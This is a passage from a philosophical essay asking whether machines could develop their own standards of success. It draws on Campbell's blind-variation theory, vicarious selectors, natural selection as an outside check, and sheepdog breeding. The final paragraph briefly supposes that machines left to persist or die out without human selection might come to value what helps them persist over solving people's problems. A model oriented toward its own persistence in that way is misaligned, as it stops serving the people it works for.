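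To apply the conclusion to machines, we must also assume that a machine could acquire a verifier in a similar way. This is plausible, since brains are physical systems, but the argument doesn't show how a machine would do it or how long it would take.

The psychologist Donald Campbell offered an account of how such verifiers arise. In 1960 he argued that all gains in knowledge, from evolution to creative thought, depend on blind variation and selective retention. Variation is blind, in Campbell's sense, when nothing indicates in advance which variations will succeed. Sutton's three-part account of discovery closely resembles this scheme.

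Testing every variation in the real world would be slow and often fatal, so organisms evolved internal substitutes, which Campbell called vicarious selectors. Sight, for example, lets an animal detect a cliff without falling off it. Like a learned value function, these substitutes are useful because they agreed with real results in the past, and they can fail when circumstances change. A sweet taste used to be a fair sign of sugar, but saccharin also tastes sweet.

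Campbell's account also leads to the objection that the argument only moves the verifier from the animal to its environment. If natural selection shaped the thrush's sense of success, the thrush's ancestors did not verify that sense themselves. Selection was an outside check, because birds whose sense was poor went hungry and left fewer young.

It seems right to reply that the question rules out human design but allows contact with the world. Hunger, for example, is an outside check that no person designed. There would be no reason to trust a verifier with no outside influence, just as the second copy of the newspaper in Wittgenstein's example can't confirm what the first one reports.

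Natural selection makes evaluators reliable only where mistakes have harmed survival or reproduction, and faulty proofs are unlikely to have done that to many of our ancestors. People's ability to check mathematics depends heavily on standards that mathematicians worked out together over centuries, so it is a poor example of a verifier that humans didn't design. But it does show that a community can develop standards without an outside teacher, and a community of machines might conceivably do the same.

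The other limit is that engineers who imitate evolution normally choose what survives, whereas nobody chose survival as the standard for wild animals. Sheepdog breeders play a similar role. They didn't design the dog's eye or its judgement of when a sheep is about to bolt, but they decided that dogs good at herding would have the puppies. To remove this human choice, engineers would have to let machines persist or die out without selecting among them. The resulting verifiers might be good at detecting what helps a machine persist, but have no particular tendency to detect whether it had solved anyone's problem.
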